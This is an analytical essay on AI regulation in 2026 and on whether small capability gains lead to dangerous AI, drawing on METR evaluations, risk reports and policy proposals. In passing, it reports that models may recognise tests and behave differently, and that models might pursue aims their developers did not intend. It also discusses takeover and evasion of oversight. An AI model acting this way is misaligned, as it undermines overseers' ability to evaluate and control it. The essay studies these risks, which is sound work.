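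The block may also have made the review less voluntary. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that companies that avoid the tests can now expect retaliation. He notes that OpenAI delayed the release of its next model after a reported request from the White House. Fable does not fit the retaliation argument well, because Anthropic says it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The episode is better evidence that cooperating gave Anthropic little protection.

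In October, Londoño made the broader case for limits on government in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026). He argued that policymakers had moved quickly to restrain AI companies while the government's power to punish them "faces few clear limits", which endangers protected speech. The James Madison Institute describes how such a power could grow, with one administration approving only models that refuse to help build cyberweapons and a later one perhaps adding conditions about what models may say. This is plausible because the later officials would need no new law. Londoño still wants AI regulated, but through a statute that covers only significant risks and gives companies a way to challenge decisions, which Congress would have to pass.

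### The bills of late 2026

Senate negotiators were already drafting a law by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the draft, which the senators had not published. The law would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws.

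A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the same month would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is the closest of the measures here to the heavy control that opponents of modest rules fear.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, and that companies now need to slow down enough to make those choices well. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development. His proposed law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training or internally using a new frontier model. It would also require outside testing and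 place independent evaluators inside the companies. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. The government could block releases and internal training under "a well-defined administrative process".

Parts of Amodei's proposal would be easy to tighten. It would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, and one group already wants it longer. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He supports the blocking power even though he doubts that any process could avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature.

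David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a rule serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which big labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports him if the law covers small companies, because a $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year and 20% for one earning $50 million. If the law covers only the largest developers, startups pay nothing, and the waiting period applies to the companies with the strongest models. Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", so his dispute with Amodei is partly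 about where to set the threshold for coverage.

### Why control grew in 2026

The administration that revoked Biden's order also created the new review and blocked Fable, so a change of government does not explain the turn toward control in 2026. The Senate draft and Sanders's bill came before the November elections. Those elections may matter more from now on, since *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño 2026) reports that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation.

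The discovery of the flaw in Fable's safeguards triggered the block, but stronger models seem to have done more than such incidents to change what people ask for. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing and said that more aggressive rules might be necessary if AI became more of a threat. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. His demands grew step by step, but he had named the condition for the later steps in advance. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules, so his stated reasons don't settle why his demands grew.

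Earlier measures contributed to tighter regulation mostly by being weak. Third Way argues that testing should be mandatory because labs can withdraw from a voluntary review at any time and because CAISI's $15 million budget is too small. Amodei likewise writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." We would expect these arguments on an enforcement-need slope. But without the voluntary review, the same people could have called for mandatory testing because nobody was checking the models, so the review may not have made a mandate much more likely.

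In a June 2026 commentary, Cato Institute scholars argue that Trump's purchases of government stakes in private companies set a precedent that helped open the way for Sanders's proposal for public ownership in AI. Sanders favored public ownership long before those purchases, so they may have made his proposal easier to defend without making him more likely to propose it.

There are too few cases to estimate how often a modest rule leads to heavy control. The 2023 reporting rule, SB 53 and the EU AI Act have not done so, but even if each had an independent 25% chance of doing so, there would be a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) that none did. SB 53 has also been in effect for less than a year. The cases do show that a slide is not inevitable, since officials withdrew one rule and replaced another with a milder version. They also show that control can grow quickly without a strict AI law coming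 first.

### Which stopping points held

Vetoes have been the most effective check on tighter AI regulation so far. Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047, and the legislature accepted a narrower law. Federal bills also face a possible veto, from a president whose administration prefers light regulation. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. But a veto cannot stop measures that a president takes alone.

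Courts have restrained the executive at least once. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts that a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction after the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use its models. The injunction is provisional, and the judge left the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons to others. The Cato Institute agrees that those questions belong to Congress. No court ended the Fable block, which lasted 18 days, a short time for a lawsuit. Anthropic negotiated with the White House in private instead. The right to sue in the Senate draft would therefore help most if judges could act quickly.

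None of these measures ended because of an expiry date, but time limits could still restrain the reviewers. Under an OpenAI proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The deadline would prevent the agency from stopping a model by delaying its review, but it would also make the review nearly worthless if the agency had too few staff.

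The bills also differ over whether federal law should limit the states. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, which could stop states from adding stricter rules. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Overriding state laws would block one route to tighter control, but it would also concentrate regulatory power in the federal government.

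A law with a fixed computing threshold can come to cover more companies without anyone voting to extend it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's complaint that a bill covering models above 10^25 operations "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls by 90% in under seven years, and more companies reach it. Letting an agency raise the threshold would fix this, but the agency may also be able to lower it. Congress could allow only increases, or add a revenue test. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small startups avoid those duties even when computing becomes cheap.

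## Do small gains in AI capability lead to dangerous systems?

In the slippery slope argument about capabilities, the first step (A) is a modest improvement, such as a model that writes somewhat better code than the last one. The feared outcome (B) is an AI catastrophe that people can no longer prevent. A could lead to B in three main ways: AI may speed up its own development, steady progress may cross a dangerous threshold, or many small harms may add up until institutions fail.

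### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good described the first route in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Using AI to improve AI does not necessarily lead to explosive growth in capability. Suppose AI improves in rounds, with a gain of 1 in the first. If each gain is half the previous one, the total stays below 2 however many rounds there are. If each gain is 1.2 times the previous one, the tenth gain is about 5 and the total after ten rounds is about 26. AI helps to improve AI in both cases, so the dispute is over how large the multiplier from one round to the next is, and how long it lasts.

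Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, expects each improvement in AI to contribute less to the next, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A billion dollars of American drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and chipmakers needed far more money and people to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, since the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. He also expects bottlenecks. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would run only ten times faster.

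Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A system might become dangerous within that range, so his argument is stronger against an intelligence explosion than against the broader claim that AI could become dangerous.

The time each round takes also matters. Many models of an intelligence explosion use the equation

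dC/dt = kC^r,

where C is capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this second result depends on treating progress as continuous. In reality, developers need months to design and train a new model. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each round adds.

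Capability can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink toward zero quickly enough. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would all fit into four years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink toward zero, but too slowly, because their total grows without limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a fast exponential rate, and eventually level off. That could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, ten years of progress would happen every year.

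Some evidence now comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was accelerating research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports the main finding, that capabilities there have progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

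Cotra estimates how much extra labor AI must supply to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times.

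On these figures, ten times the labor produces only twice the progress. That fits Thorstad's view, but it can't confirm diminishing returns, because Cotra assumed them in the calculation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes more narrowly that the doubling rules out the idea that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel most of the benefit of extra labor. Such a shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

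Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Full disclosure might not settle the question either. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because an explosion depends on whether the returns hold up later.

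### Crossing a threshold

AI progress can become dangerous without accelerating. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% accuracy it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. An increase of less than five percentage points in the accuracy of each step is therefore enough to make a nearly hopeless attack likely to succeed.

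These numbers are also somewhat reassuring, because testers could detect the danger at an intermediate stage. If they had the 99% system attempt the whole attack, it would succeed about a third of the time, and the developer could add safeguards before building a better system. Defenders could also use similar systems to find and fix the weaknesses first, which would make the attack harder.

This works only if developers build and test a system at the intermediate stage, and they might go from 95% to 99.9% in a single release. Ord lists this among the dangers of using AI to speed up AI research, since larger jumps between models leave society less chance to learn from moderately powerful ones. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.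 In the second case, developers could miss the warning even if they tested a system at the intermediate stage.

### What the time horizons measure

The best-known measure of progress toward such thresholds is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this time to the system's chance of completing the task.

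The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

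The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The extrapolated horizon could therefore be anywhere from roughly 120 to 620 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so this uncertainty matters less than the wide range suggests.

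A larger problem is that most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

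*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's work with what OpenAI and Google found when they measured AI on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons doubled as fast as METR's do, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly and that the gap is widening.

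A success rate of 50% is also too low for much ordinary work, though it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A system that can do seven weeks of programming could find flaws in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief. Whether it causes harm depends on who has access to it, what safeguards it has and how it tends to behave when unmonitored.

Limited capabilities, more than those other protections, seem to keep the risk low today. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or training. The review was fairly brief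 and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

If the reviewers are right, each gain in capability removes some of the protection, even if the gain itself does no harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic and a 0.1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The overall risk is 1 in 100,000. If a series of small improvements raises the chance of success to 10%, the risk becomes 1 in 1,000, even though the model is no more likely to try. Better safeguards or training could offset this, but they would have to improve as quickly as the capabilities.

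### Harms that add up

A catastrophe could also happen without any single dangerous system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. On the accumulative path, AI contributes to manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and a loss of trust. Each harm is tolerable alone, but together they weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

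Harms from AI accumulate when they occur faster than people can repair them. If AI does 10 units of damage a year and institutions can repair 12, nothing builds up. If the damage rises to 15 units, 3 are left over each year. The backlog grows faster if the damage also weakens the institutions. For example, voters who distrust all news cannot agree on what to fix.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new ability affects society only as people adopt it, and that adoption takes decades because organizations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor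 therefore favor making society more resilient over restricting what developers build.

They have since agreed, in a late 2025 article written with members of the AI Futures Project, that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they doubt that it will. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's judgment tasks in November 2026 and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. He added that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

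Slow adoption is a good reply to the accumulation argument, but a weaker one to the other two. An intelligence explosion would require only a few labs to adopt AI for their own research, and they already have. A criminal group could use a dangerous model even if hospitals and banks were slow to reorganize around AI.

The accumulation argument also gives little reason to refuse the next small gain in capability. Manipulation and surveillance could increase because more people use existing models, so the harms might build up even if capabilities stopped improving. The argument supports repairing the damage faster, whatever developers do next.

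### Does one step make the next harder to refuse?

Most of these arguments are forecasts. If time horizons will reach 270 hours next year whatever one lab does, that lab cannot prevent it by withholding this month's model. A true slippery slope argument also claims that taking one step makes the next harder to refuse.

Competition between labs is the most plausible way for small gains in capability to lead to dangerous systems. Suppose a lab thinks that pausing to work on safety is worth 10, and that the pause would cost it 6 in lost business if its rivals' models are about as good as its own. The lab pauses. If a rival then releases a better model, customers start to leave, the cost of pausing rises to 14, and the lab resumes development. Its next release puts the same pressure on the rival. Each improvement may be small and safe, but it makes pausing more expensive for other labs.

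Competition reduces the difference any one lab makes. If a lab skips a step and there is a 90% chance that a rival takes it within a few months, the lab has lowered the probability of that step by only 10 percentage points. If all the leading labs skipped it together, the probability would fall much further. The slippery slope argument therefore supports an agreement among labs much more strongly than it supports one lab stopping alone.

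Anthropic's experience fits the argument that rivals' progress makes a company's safety promises harder to keep. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

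The decision is weaker evidence that Anthropic's own small gains carried it down a slope. If the company had not improved its models since 2023, it would have faced the same rivals from a worse position. But its models put pressure on those rivals, so it helped to create the race that it later gave as a reason for the decision. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public since February, which gives it more investors who would lose money in a pause. Like the marijuana industry in Volokh's example, they have a financial interest in the next step.

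### Could a capability line hold?

If labs agreed to stop somewhere, they could use a capability line, a level of AI ability at which developers must halt or add safeguards. Speed limits work as stopping points partly because drivers and police can both measure speed.

Capability is harder to measure. Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in the fall that it might reach that rate imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values above and below 2, so it doesn't settle the question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's July models. It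 agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic did so for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between one risk report and the next. There can be good reasons for this, since early definitions were often vague. But a company that is free to change its own thresholds as its models approach them will find it easy to justify doing so.

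AI companies seem more likely to keep safety commitments that are easy to follow. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for helping people make biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. The company could keep that commitment and still sell its product. A commitment to halt is much harder to keep, and Anthropic gave up a commitment of that kind.

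Developers could allow for poor measurement by setting a lower limit. If systems became dangerous at a horizon of 200 hours, and measured horizons might be too low by a factor of 2.3, the limit would be a measured horizon of about 87 hours. At the current rate of progress, developers would reach this limit only about four months sooner. A lab acting alone might consider that delay ruinous. If outside evaluators applied the same limit to every leading lab, none would lose ground to another, though labs outside the agreement could still catch up.

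Amodei's proposed waiting period would avoid some of the measurement problem by setting a minimum length for each round. In Ord's model, this minimum is enough to rule out growth to infinity, though each round could still bring a large and dangerous gain. Someone would still have to judge which models are strong enough for the wait to apply.
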